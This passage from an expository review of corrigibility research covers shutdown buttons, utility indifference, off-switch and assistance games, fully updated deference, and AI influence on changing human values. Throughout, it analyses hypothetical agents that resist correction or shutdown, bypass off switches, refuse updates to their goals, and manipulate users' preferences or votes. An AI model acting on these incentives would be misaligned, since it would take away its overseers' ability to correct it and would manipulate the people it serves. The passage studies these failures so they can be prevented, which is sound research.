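B and C must also agree whenever the sensor works. To achieve this, designers can put the agent in a few situations where they know the sensor works, read off the agent's reward forecasts, and solve a set of linear equations for C(u). Everitt and Hutter tried this in a model with 20 states, which combined five conditions of the world with four of the sensor (working, reversed, stuck at −3 or stuck at 3). The model had seven possible rewards and ten candidate utility functions, and two well-chosen states with a working sensor were enough to recover C(u). A reward maximizer always chose a state with the sensor stuck at 3. Under most settings, the restricted agent could choose only states with a working sensor.

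That agent knew exactly which state each action led to. In a realistic setting, almost any action has a tiny chance of damaging a sensor, and the rule as written would forbid every such action. Everitt and Hutter ask whether the condition could hold on average instead, and how closely B and C have to agree. Their proof also covers only one action followed by one reward, so it doesn't show what happens when an agent learns over a lifetime.

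### Compensating the agent for a change of values

Armstrong's design drops probabilities over utility functions. It grew out of *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010), which describes an AI whose motives are uncertain and a person ready to blow it up at the first sign of betrayal. A clever AI would take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person before misbehaving. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to whether the signal to destroy it gets through.

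Armstrong later applied this to changes of values. The agent maximizes one utility function, u, until a signal replaces it with another, v. At that moment, its program adds two fixed amounts to v:

new utility = v − E(v | the change happens) + E(u | the change is blocked)

The first amount subtracts what the agent expects to get from v. The second adds what it would have expected to get by keeping u. The signal passes through a random event with a tiny chance of stopping it permanently, so that "the change is blocked" is a real possibility.

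Suppose the agent in the grid has ten steps of reward ahead of it. It expects 20 from rocks under its initial function, and would expect 10 from the diamond after a correction. With the compensation, it gets 10 − 10 + 20 = 20 after the correction, the same as if it had never met the user, so it has no reason to avoid the user or to seek a correction. The added amounts don't depend on what it does afterwards, so after the correction it works for diamonds alone. Armstrong proves that such an agent acts purely for u before the change and purely for v after it, if the utilities it can achieve are bounded.

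Armstrong admits that this makes the agent careless about its future goals. It will trap the diamond in a corner to reach the rocks one step sooner, even if it knows the user is about to ask for diamonds, because the loss to v cancels out of the formula while the small gain to u remains. An agent that scores plans with its current function and ignores future changes would do the same.

Soares and colleagues examine the method in the case of a shutdown button. The agent has a normal utility function, U_N, and another, U_S, that takes over if someone presses the button. If shutting down is worth too little, the agent will try to prevent the press. If it is worth too much, the agent will try to bring it about, perhaps by doing something harmful to alarm its programmers. The compensation for an action a balances the two:

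f(a) = E(U_N | not pressed, a) − E(U_S | pressed, a)

Their first objection is that the agent has no reason to preserve its ability to shut down. Suppose it is writing control software for construction machines. If the machines obey the shutdown button, normal work is worth 100 and a shutdown is worth 0. If they ignore the button, the agent saves a little effort, so normal work is worth 100.1, but a shutdown that leaves the machines running is worth −1,000. When someone presses the button, the compensation raises these shutdown values to 100 and 100.1, so the agent builds the machines that ignore the button, however much damage they would do. *Corrigibility* says Armstrong's own version avoids this failure, but Armstrong lists it as a remaining problem that a small change might solve.

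The other objection is that the agent can "manage the news". Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent just watches, the toss is worth 5 on average. But it could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so E(U_N | not pressed) is 10. The compensation therefore gives the agent 10 after tails as well, and it builds the arm. An agent that couldn't reach the button might commit itself to destructive behaviour after every bad outcome, so that its programmers would press the button.

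Soares and colleagues think the coin problem may be fixable if the agent considers what would have happened without a press, instead of conditioning on there being none. They find the construction-machine problem harder because it comes from the balancing that makes the agent indifferent.

### The five designs compared

These designs remove reasons to tamper with the goal or the evidence about it, but designers still have to decide which goal to specify. Fake diamonds on the camera lens also remain a problem unless the reward depends on the agent's full history or its beliefs. The table lists the two versions of the current-function design separately.

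| Design | Behaviour in the grid | Guarantee | Depends on | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current function, foreseeing its own change | avoids the user, gathers rocks | only wants to preserve its function | a function that affects the world only through actions, scores only the world and reveals nothing about it | resists correction |
| Current function, ignoring future change | accepts correction on its way, gathers the diamond | no reason to influence its function | a function that affects the world only through actions and scores only the world | doesn't seek or prepare for correction |
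| Direct learning | visits the user, gathers the diamond | only wants better evidence | a likelihood written by the designers | may ignore good advice or press people for answers |
| Counterfactual learning | predicts the correction, gathers the diamond | only wants evidence of what people would have said | a good default policy and predictable people | may ignore real updates |
| Consistent actions only | gathers the diamond, leaves its sensor alone | gains nothing by faking rewards | exact agreement between forecasts and beliefs | proved for one action only, and may forbid ordinary actions |
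| Indifference to value change | gathers rocks until corrected, then the diamond | gains nothing by causing or blocking a change | correctly calculated compensation | sacrifices future goals and may not preserve the means of correction |

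## Does uncertainty about values keep the agent open to human correction?

The delivery robot with fixed utilities had a reason to block its designers' fix because it was certain those utilities were right. An agent that treats the person's goal as a hidden fact lacks this certainty. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and his colleagues argue that such an agent has a positive reason to let people switch it off.

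### Serving a goal that only the person knows

The argument that uncertainty keeps an agent open to correction uses a framework from *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). The framework builds on inverse reinforcement learning, where a machine infers a reward function from someone's behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the machine shouldn't simply adopt the function it infers. A robot that watches people in the morning can learn that they want coffee, but it shouldn't want coffee itself. Its objective should always be the person's reward, and what it learns should only make it better at serving that objective.

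Researchers now call this model an assistance game. Shah argued that an optimal robot in such a game can't rig what it learns. The person and the robot share a reward that depends on a parameter θ, which the person knows but the robot has only a prior over.

A person who shares a reward with a robot has a reason to teach it. In one example, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either fifty of each kind or ninety of one kind. Suppose θ is 0.49. A person who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would infer that staples are better and make ninety, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, they lose 0.02, but a robot that infers they are nearly indifferent will make fifty of each, worth 50.

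Such games are hard to solve. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes planning over the robot's possible beliefs as still intractable while the robot is running. However, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms for a version with repeated interaction.

### What waiting is worth

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models shutdown as a single decision. A robot is considering an action worth U to a person, but it doesn't know U. It can act at once, bypassing the off switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the switch.

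A person who knows U and never makes a mistake allows the action only if it does no harm, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Without waiting, the robot's best option is worth max(E[U], 0). The gain from waiting is therefore

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

max(U, 0) is always at least U and at least 0, so its average is at least E[U] and at least 0. Δ is therefore never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks that U could be either positive or negative.

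Suppose the delivery robot is considering leaving a parcel with a neighbour. It assigns probability 0.6 to this being worth +1 and probability 0.4 to it being worth −1. Acting alone is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If it waits, the customer stops it in the bad case, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. The robot therefore has a reason to keep its switch working, whereas Armstrong's compensation method could only make an agent indifferent to the switch.

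The gain depends on the customer pressing the switch *because* the action is bad. If lightning stopped the robot half the time, waiting would be worth only 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. A robot that modelled its customer as a random process would gain nothing by keeping the switch.

### When the person makes mistakes

Now suppose the customer gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is worth

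0.6 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × e = 0.6 − e

so the robot waits only while e is below 0.4. More generally, if a good action gains as much as a bad one loses, a robot inclined to act will wait only if the person is less likely to make a mistake than the action is to be bad. A robot that is 99 per cent sure of its action stops waiting for anyone who is wrong more than one time in a hundred. A robot that is completely sure won't wait for anyone who ever makes a mistake.

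People may make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. To allow for this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues let π(U) be the probability that the person allows an action worth U. If the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they prove that

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

Here π′ is the slope of π, and a correction means that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the person's decisions follow the action's value. The second term is the robot's loss if the corrections were unrelated to U. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

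Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car knows what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving. The same calculation that makes a robot wait for a competent adult makes the car ignore the toddler, but the robot does this calculation using its own estimate of the person's competence.

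*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* examines, among other problems, how even a reliable person may not be worth asking if asking has a downside. If the customer never errs, waiting for them gains the robot 0.4 when it is 60 per cent sure of its action, but only 0.01 when it is 99 per cent sure. In the second case, the robot won't wait if it loses more than 0.01 from the delay.

### Too much uncertainty makes the robot useless

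Designers might try to keep the robot waiting by making it more uncertain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a model where each customer gives the robot a noisy estimate of U. The designers can program the robot to treat these estimates as noisier than they are. This strengthens its incentive to wait but reduces the value it produces, which is highest when its uncertainty matches the correct Bayesian posterior.

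The loss is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from. Suppose it can propose one of ten errands, only one of which the customer wants, and the customer's mumbled request points to the right one 70 per cent of the time. A robot that gives the request appropriate weight proposes the right errand 70 per cent of the time. If its designers have programmed it to treat the request as pure noise, it picks at random and is right 10 per cent of the time. It still waits for approval every time, but the customer usually has to refuse.

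### Should a robot always obey?

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders from a person. The robot uses the orders to infer what the person values, then decides whether to carry out the latest one. The paper proves that the best robot obeys every order if and only if the person is perfectly rational. Otherwise, the person does better with a robot that sometimes disobeys, because a robot that always obeys cannot correct the person's mistakes. As the robot learns, it becomes less obedient, until it follows an order only if it is the best one.

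*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether this disobedience is desirable. Disobedience benefits the person if the robot has a good model of what they value. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots whose models left out features the person cared about disobeyed too often, and some did worse than a robot that obeyed blindly. Adding irrelevant features was much less harmful. It made the robots more obedient than necessary, but in the long run they still did better than a blindly obedient robot.

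Suppose the delivery robot's only candidate goals are "fast" and "unbroken", and it plans a quick, careful delivery at three in the morning. The plan scores +1 under both goals, so the robot is certain that U = 1 even though it doesn't know which goal the customer has. The customer, who wants to sleep, presses the off switch. Neither goal would give the customer a reason to do this, so the robot treats the press as a mistake. If it had expected the press, it would have preferred to disable the switch beforehand.

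Milli and colleagues suggest a way to test whether a robot's model of a person's values is missing features. The robot obeys an initial series of orders, ten in their simulation. It estimates the person's values separately from each order and checks whether that estimate would have led it to choose the action ordered. If too many estimates fail this check, the model is probably missing something, and the robot continues to obey. In the simulation, the test helped robots whose models were missing features and did not hurt the others in the long run.

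A more basic problem is that a person may not have a utility function at all. *The Specification Trap* (2025) points out that uncertainty about this is different from uncertainty about *which* utility function they have. If some human values can't be compared on a common scale, every candidate utility function in the robot's pool is wrong.

### Mistakes that orders can't correct

The strongest argument for an off switch is that the designers may have made a mistake they don't know about. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that a value learner may ignore the switch in this case. In the paper's example, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. One robot in ten has a sign error and computes 2 + 52θ instead, which gives 2 or 54.

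Both of these numbers are greater than 1, so a faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the person orders and whatever it learns about θ. In 5 per cent of cases, the robot is faulty and θ is 1, so the person loses 50, which contributes −2.5 to the average result. Nothing in the game is worth more than 2, so the average is negative however well the person chooses their orders. Adding an off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it, because the faulty robot values shutting down at 0.

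If the program always carries out a shutdown order, the person can order the safe action and switch off any robot that starts on the risky one. The expected value is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But if the faulty robot can find a route to the risky outcome that avoids the switch, it takes that route and the loss returns. Carey therefore wants a shutdown module that is small enough to verify, works even when the rest of the program is wrong, and gives the agent no incentive to remove it. Carey thinks this is feasible but doesn't provide a design.

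The test for missing features would not catch all of these errors. In another of Carey's examples, a person repeatedly chooses a better action over a worse one, but the robot's model treats the two as the same. The robot predicts every order correctly, passes the test, and then always performs the worse action. If the better action were shutting down, the robot would ignore shutdown orders permanently.

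A robot may also ignore people without any programming error. Neth describes an assistant, Rob, deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Alice's answer always reflects what she wants, asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, since there is a 0.9 chance that she wants the booking and its average value in that case is 45. If her answer is misleading with probability ε, because she misspeaks or is deceiving herself, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε. Rob therefore books without asking if ε exceeds about 1.2 per cent.

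By Good's theorem about free information, Rob never does worse by listening to Alice and then choosing freely than by choosing without listening. But deferring means doing what she says. With ε at 2 per cent, Rob would book the hotel whatever she answered, so it gains nothing by listening and loses about 0.3 by obeying.

Neth accepts that Rob is right to book the hotel if his prior is reasonable, since Alice then probably does want it. But the off-switch game was appealing because designers who can't write down the right reward function could rely on the robot to defer. If deference depends on the prior, they have to get the prior right instead, which is presumably just as hard.

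### When the person knows less than the machine

The off-switch theorem also assumes that the person knows everything relevant about the action. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption but keep the person perfectly rational. In their example, a user wants to delete some files. The user knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows whether the deletion code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

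| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user learns nothing about the code. The user then does best by refusing on version 1.0 and agreeing on version 2.0, for an average of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only with modern code, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 7/4. So the best assistant sometimes bypasses the off switch, even though it shares the user's goal and the user never makes a mistake.

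If the assistant could tell the user which code it had, the user could make every decision, and the average would rise to (3 + 5) / 4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that whenever the assistant can report everything it has observed, it can safely leave the decision to the user. If it can send only limited messages, communication may not help and can even make the best assistant defer less. Giving the user more information, or the assistant less, can also make the best assistant defer less.

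*Human Control* (2023) lists conditions under which an agent of this kind shuts down when it should. Two of the conditions are that the agent knows what the person has observed and that the person never asks for an unnecessary shutdown.

### When there is nothing left to learn

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about U only from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the robot had other sources of information about U, it might disable its switch, consult them, and then decide for itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls this the *problem of fully updated deference* and considers it a fundamental obstacle.

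Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of an AI that thinks people want one of three things: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer reaches for the off switch. The AI concludes that blue paperclips are wrong. If it guesses between the other two, it has an even chance of being right, so guessing is worth 0.5 on a scale where 1 is the best it could achieve. If people left to themselves would achieve 0.6, shutting down is better than guessing. But the AI could also keep the programmer away from the switch, find out which product people want, and make that. If this is worth 0.95 after subtracting the resources used to find out, the AI resists. It can work this out before it learns the answer, so its uncertainty doesn't make it defer.

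Yudkowsky argues that limiting how much the AI learns would also remove its reason to defer. If people's behaviour revealed nothing about the right goal, the AI would have no reason to expect them to pursue that goal well after shutting it down. And if no observation could settle its remaining uncertainty, the AI would maximize the average of the candidate utility functions, as if it had a single fixed one.

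An assistance game can remove the agent's uncertainty even when everything works as intended. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) notes that in an efficient solution, the person might communicate θ at the start, after which both players maximize a known reward. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that an agent with a settled goal may treat people's power to overrule it as a drawback, even if the goal is their welfare.

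In an exchange that Astral Codex Ten published, Russell replied to Yudkowsky that staying switched on to observe people is itself an action, so the AI should announce it and wait, unless it is already certain that people would agree. He also thought the paperclip example assumed a prior that absurdly ruled out everything people might want. Even if a prior excluded the true utility function, it might include one so close that maximizing it gave people 99.9 per cent of the value they could have had, which would probably still be far better than people could manage alone.

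Yudkowsky doubted that anyone knew how to write a rule that would get that close to human values. He expected any available rule to produce a final average so far from them that maximizing it would destroy everything people care about. Astral Codex Ten concluded that the dispute depends on whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that can no longer be corrected.

Russell's first reply works only if the AI expects people's decisions to be good by the standard it will eventually adopt. With a sound evidence rule, that standard is what people want, so it does little harm when the AI stops deferring to them. With an unsound rule, people will try to stop the AI for reasons missing from its model, and it will dismiss their objections as mistakes, as the delivery robot did. Yudkowsky's argument therefore shows that uncertainty can't make up for a bad evidence rule, but not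 that every value learner becomes dangerous once it has finished learning.

### New evidence or a new rule

A value learner can be open to evidence without being open to changes in its evidence rule. The sandwich drone, for example, had a reason to keep its faulty phone rule. In the off-switch game, the evidence rule determines what the robot infers from a press of the switch, so changing the rule can affect whether the robot waits.

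Suppose the robot is 80 per cent sure that leaving a parcel with a neighbour is worth +1 and not −1, and its decision rule is based on customers answering wrongly 30 per cent of the time. Acting alone is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and waiting for the customer's answer is worth 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, so it acts alone. The designers then discover that customers are wrong only 1 per cent of the time, and they write a new rule under which waiting is worth 0.79. But the robot evaluates the update by its old rule, which still values waiting at only 0.5. It predicts that the update would make it wait and so lower the expected value of every such delivery by 0.1, which gives it a reason to refuse the change that would make it listen to customers.

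As with the drone, the designers could avoid this conflict by letting the original rule learn the error rate from evidence, but they would have to foresee the need to do so. In the exchange with Russell, Yudkowsky said that even an AI that had learned human values perfectly "still wouldn't let you edit the meta utility function", his term for the rule that turns evidence into a goal.

Some researchers therefore no longer try to derive deference from uncertainty. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that the off-switch result applies only to an AI that is trying to serve a person's utility function, which nobody knows how to guarantee. It proposes a way to modify any goal so that an agent pursuing it will accept updates to the goal. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi makes deference a separate objective that takes strict priority over the task, along with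 objectives for keeping the switch accessible, telling the truth and limiting side effects. Nayebi proves that such an agent defers in the partially observable off-switch game. In the file-deletion example, if the agent couldn't tell the user which code it had, it would always wait, and the pair would average 1 instead of 7/4.

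## What should it learn when people's values change?

The off-switch game, the direct learning design and the definition of an uninfluenceable process all assume that the right utility function is fixed before the agent first acts. But people's values change, and an agent that talks to people every day can help change them.

In the earlier example, the delivery robot could favour "fast" by asking customers who hadn't opened their parcels. Their answers were misleading, so a good evidence rule would discount them. Suppose the robot instead keeps sending customers messages that make them impatient, and a month later they say "fast". An evidence rule has no reason to discount this answer, because it is an accurate report of what the customers now want. The robot has changed the values it was meant to learn as well as the evidence about them. P(R | μ), the chance that R is the right function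 in environment μ, therefore has no definite value until the designers specify whether it refers to the customers' values last month, today or next year.

### A drug that makes people easy to satisfy

Demski and Garrabrant imagine a drug that makes people care only about taking the drug. An agent that correctly locates value in people, rather than in a button or a box, could still have a reason to give them the drug, because drugged people are easier to satisfy. Demski and Garrabrant see this as part of a pattern: "Anything marked as the true repository of value gets hacked." Designers need what the two call a stable pointer, a reference to people's values that gives the agent no reason to tamper with those values.

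Whether the agent hands out the drug depends on when it reads the person's values. Suppose the agent will serve someone for ten days. Before the first dose, this person rates a day of ordinary help at 6 and a day on the drug at 0. After the first dose, they rate a day on the drug at 10 and an ordinary day at 0. Below, "at each moment" means that each day is rated by the values the person has when they wake up that morning.

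| The agent serves the person's values | Ten ordinary days | Ten days on the drug | Gives the drug? |
|---|---|---|---|
| at the start | 60 | 0 | no |
| at each moment | 60 | 90 | yes |
| at the end | 60 | 100 | yes |
| as they would have been without the agent | 60 | 0 | no |

The first and last rows look safe only because the person starts out sober. If somebody else has already supplied the drug when the agent arrives, an agent serving the starting values will keep supplying it and has a reason to prevent recovery. An agent serving the values the person would have had without the agent will stop on the fourth day if the person would have recovered alone after three, but will never stop if they would never have recovered.

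### Eight ways to serve a changing person

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a formal model of this problem, the Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process. An ordinary Markov decision process has states of the world, actions, probabilities for the next state and one reward function. The new model adds θ, the person's cognitive state, which covers beliefs and moods as well as preferences. An action can change θ and the world together:

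T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

Each cognitive state θ has its own reward function, R_θ, which can score any step, including steps the person experiences in a different state. For example, a sober person can have views about days they spend on a drug. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best under every R_θ the person could come to have.

In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob currently gives a step without them a score of 10 and a step with them −100. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives a step with them 100 and a step without them −100. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet. His assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would hate the life.

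Carroll and colleagues worked out what the best policy would be under eight notions of alignment:

| Notion | Scores each step by | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | his values at that step | converts him | leaves him alone |
| Final reward | his values at the end | converts him | pushes him into poetry, then stops at the last step |
| Initial reward | his values at the start | leaves him alone | pushes him into poetry |
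| Natural shifts reward | the values he would have had at that step without the system | leaves him alone | pushes him into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | his values at that step, with no policy allowed that alters how they develop | leaves him alone | leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | his present values, looking one step ahead | leaves him alone | pushes him into poetry |
| Privileged reward | one set of values that the designers pick | depends on their pick | depends on their pick |
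| ParetoUD | every set he could have, none of which may rate the policy below doing nothing | leaves him alone | leaves him alone |

If the assistant serves people's starting values, it protects Bob but makes Derek miserable, because it can fulfil his ambition only by giving him a life that he rates at −10 a step. If it optimizes for final reward instead, it stops encouraging Derek just before the end, so that he recovers his ambition and looks back with approval on years he hated.

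Only the constrained notion and ParetoUD leave both men alone, but they fail in Diana's case. Diana is slumped on the couch with her phone and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercise. Once she has exercised, she does want nudges, even for times when she is tired. Carroll and colleagues gave her exactly the same numbers as Bob, so any notion that stops an AI from converting Bob to conspiracy theories also stops the trainer from nudging Diana. Some readers will think the trainer should respect her refusal, but anyone who wants Bob left alone and Diana nudged can't get both from a rule that uses only the numbers. One could reply that the model should include whatever makes the two cases different. Carroll and colleagues accept this in principle but doubt that designers could ever elicit it all.

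They conclude that all eight notions either permit unwanted influence or are impractically cautious. ParetoUD, their own proposal, can arguably have both faults. It won't let a trainer nudge Diana, but in a further example it lets an assistant frighten Charlie. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but always drinks one less than he aims for. The assistant can frighten him about dehydration until he aims for three. ParetoUD selects this policy because every version of Charlie rates it at least as highly as doing nothing.

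Changing how far ahead the system plans doesn't solve the problem either. Carroll and colleagues study a simple class of cases with two reward functions and an irreversible change from one to the other. They prove that if the person's average reward can be higher after the change than without it, a system maximizing real-time reward will cause the change once it plans far enough ahead. But planning only a short way ahead can also harm people. A news service that looks one step ahead gives trusting readers clickbait every time, while one that looks further ahead gives them proper news until the last step, when it no longer has any use for their trust.

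Perhaps Bob and Diana each have one unchanging set of true values, which their moods and mistaken beliefs obscure. Petersen's second description of Scrooge, as a man who always wanted to be happy, fits this view. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed serving what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster". Carroll and colleagues reply that nobody can put a person into this ideal state to ask them, and that no known method reliably removes the bias from ordinary answers. Whether or not Bob has one true set of values, designers will get different answers from him on different days and will have to decide which to use.

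### Which self should choose?

People face the choice between present and future values even without AI. The philosopher Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, describes spending a long time deciding whether to adopt a child. Someone who now prefers to stay child-free might come to prefer having the child after becoming a parent. L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that a decision which changes the self has no rational basis. Pettigrew disagrees, and treats a person as a collective of past, present and future selves. *Choosing for Changing Selves* proposes that the person should act on a weighted average of those selves' values.

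The result then depends on the weights. Suppose we score every step of Bob's life by both the present Bob's values and the converted Bob's, and give each a weight of one half. Showing him conspiracy theories scores 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 100 = 0 per step, and leaving him alone scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−100) = −45. Converting him therefore has the higher average unless the present Bob's weight exceeds about 0.65. This is a crude use of Pettigrew's theory, which concerns people choosing for themselves, but it shows how much designers would have to decide before averaging could protect anyone from manipulation.

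It also assumes that the two Bobs' numbers are on the same scale. If they aren't, each Bob has a reason to exaggerate. The present Bob could raise his objection from −100 to −100,000 so that conversion is never worthwhile, and the conspiracy theorist could raise his approval to match. Carroll and colleagues point out that this escalation has no natural end. They also worry that someone who reassesses the weights at every decision will make plans and then abandon them.

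Philosophers have suggested simpler tests for one person influencing another. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein hold that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off by their own judgment afterwards. The drug passes this test. Pettigrew later proposed that people should approve both before and after, a test the drug fails, and ParetoUD extends this idea to whole policies and to every self a person might become. Requiring more selves to agree makes manipulation harder, but it also lets each self block change, including selves the person would be glad to outgrow.

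### Limiting influence instead of forbidding it

Recent work has mostly tried to separate good changes from bad ones. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) finds that people's moral preferences shift between sessions, and argues that an AI should follow legitimate changes and may ignore illegitimate ones. Later answers that come from more careful thought should count. Two identical changes in a person's answers could therefore call for different treatment, so designers need to know what caused each one.

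When users are asked for their preferences can matter as much as what changed those preferences. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) notes that developers typically collect preferences in single interactions, which is when relationship-seeking AI is most appealing. Users can grow to like a more functional model over time. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) asks whether AI systems should cater to what users want now or challenge them for their long-term benefit.

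Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, extend the model of Carroll and colleagues. They regard influence on preferences as natural and unavoidable, and criticize ParetoUD because it would often recommend doing nothing. Their system would improve people's well-being as best it can estimate it, subject to several constraints. One is that people shouldn't look back on the outcome with much regret. Another is that the system shouldn't make their factual beliefs less accurate. The drug could satisfy both, since its users have no regrets and needn't believe anything false. Stopping it falls to a third constraint, on the size of the influence. Under the system's policy π and a baseline policy π₀, the distance at step t is

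Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀])

where θ now stands for the person's preferences alone, without their beliefs, and d measures how far apart the two averages are. Kanwal and Tran cap this distance at every step and also cap its sum over time.

The first cap is described as a limit on how fast preferences may shift, but the formula limits how far they may ever get from the baseline. This protects well against a drug given in small doses, but it restricts a slow education just as strictly. The second cap counts a lasting change again at every step, so if the total allowance is 1, a permanent shift of 0.02 uses it up in fifty steps. Because the formula compares averages, it can also miss large changes that cancel out. Suppose θ, the weight a customer gives to speed, starts at 0.5. If a robot tosses a coin to decide whether to push θ to 0 or to 1, the average stays at 0.5, so Δ is zero. The chess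 player that swapped its reward functions before a coin toss exploited the same kind of gap. Designers could close it by comparing whole distributions instead of averages.

Much depends on the choice of baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education it could be a human tutor instead of no intervention, and they concede that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate when someone's existing preferences involve addiction or discrimination. They leave the baseline, the distance and the limits for others to choose, and say these choices are partly moral. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further and argues that alignment shouldn't treat preferences as basic. Designers would then have to say what standard to use instead.

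### Does an uninfluenceable goal bring back the frozen one?

Armstrong and colleagues warned that a learning process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. If people can change the process, its result depends on what they do, which the agent's actions affect. The alternative is to settle the process in advance, which sounds uncomfortably like the fixed utility function that value learning was supposed to replace.

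The best argument for settling this in advance is that the designers can fix a *pointer* to people's values while leaving the values themselves free to change. The first delivery robot had 10, 7 and 2 written into it, but a robot that serves "what customers would want if the robot weren't here" can switch from "fast" to "unbroken" next year without anyone changing its program. Fixing the pointer also protects the customers. If they could rewrite the robot's goal, a robot able to change the customers could use them to change its goal. Someone on the drug, if asked to revise the agent's goal, will revise it in favour of the drug.

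The argument against fixing the pointer in advance begins with Bob and Diana. Designers must say beforehand which changes in people's values count, and they can't work this out from the numbers alone. Suppose customers learn from talking to the robot that its night deliveries wake their neighbours, and decide they would rather wait until morning. They would never have learned this without the robot, so the change doesn't count under the pointer above, and the robot goes on delivering at three in the morning. If the designers try to replace the pointer, the robot scores the replacement by the old one, so it has a reason to refuse.

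Societies change their values too, through cultural drift, new generations or sudden shifts in circumstances. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that AI assistants fail to account for such changes when they target a user's current inferred preferences. Updating the target more often would help if the new preferences were people's own, but would only speed up the manipulation if the AI had produced them.

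So an uninfluenceable goal lets what people want change, but it still freezes the rule for deciding which changes count. How bad this is depends on how much growth the original rule allows. The counterfactual construction works with any default policy, so designers could choose one in which the robot talks honestly with its customers instead of one in which it is absent. The robot would then serve the values people would have had after those conversations, and the wish for quiet nights would count. This is the same approach as Kanwal and Tran's human tutor. The designers would still have to define an honest conversation in advance, and the robot would have to predict where it leads.

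Designers who prefer to keep the rule open could try to remove the agent's motive for exploiting it. An agent that plans as though its present function will never change has no reason to steer people's later corrections. But it serves what Carroll and colleagues call initial reward, and it can still change people as a side effect. It would frighten Charlie about dehydration, because a frightened Charlie drinks the two units he originally wanted. It may already have changed the people who later correct it. Retraining it regularly on people's latest values wouldn't necessarily help, since a converted Bob will ask for more conspiracy theories each time.

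The remaining hope is the "almost unriggable" process that Armstrong and colleagues left for later research. Suppose customers vote every thirty days on whether the robot should be fast or careful, and it scores one more point a day under "fast". A persuasion campaign that wins one of these votes then gains the robot 30 points. If it would lose 40 points by neglecting deliveries during the campaign, it has no reason to run one, although the process is formally riggable. The customers can still change the goal. But this only works if campaigning loses the robot more points than it gains. A more capable robot that could win the same vote while losing only 10 points would run the campaign.

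## Do trained AI systems manipulate the feedback they learn from?

Dewey's value learner keeps its own pool of candidate utility functions, weighs them by the evidence and acts on the result. Developers of today's language models divide this work between two systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, they take a model that already writes fluent text, collect several of its responses to each prompt, and ask people or another model which response is better. They then fit a second neural network, the reward model, to those judgements. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, describe the usual method, which assumes that people prefer a response scoring r₁ to one scoring r₂ with probability

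1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁))

A one-point lead therefore means that people prefer the response about 73 per cent of the time. Finally, the developers train the language model to give higher-scoring responses, with a penalty for differing too much from the original model.

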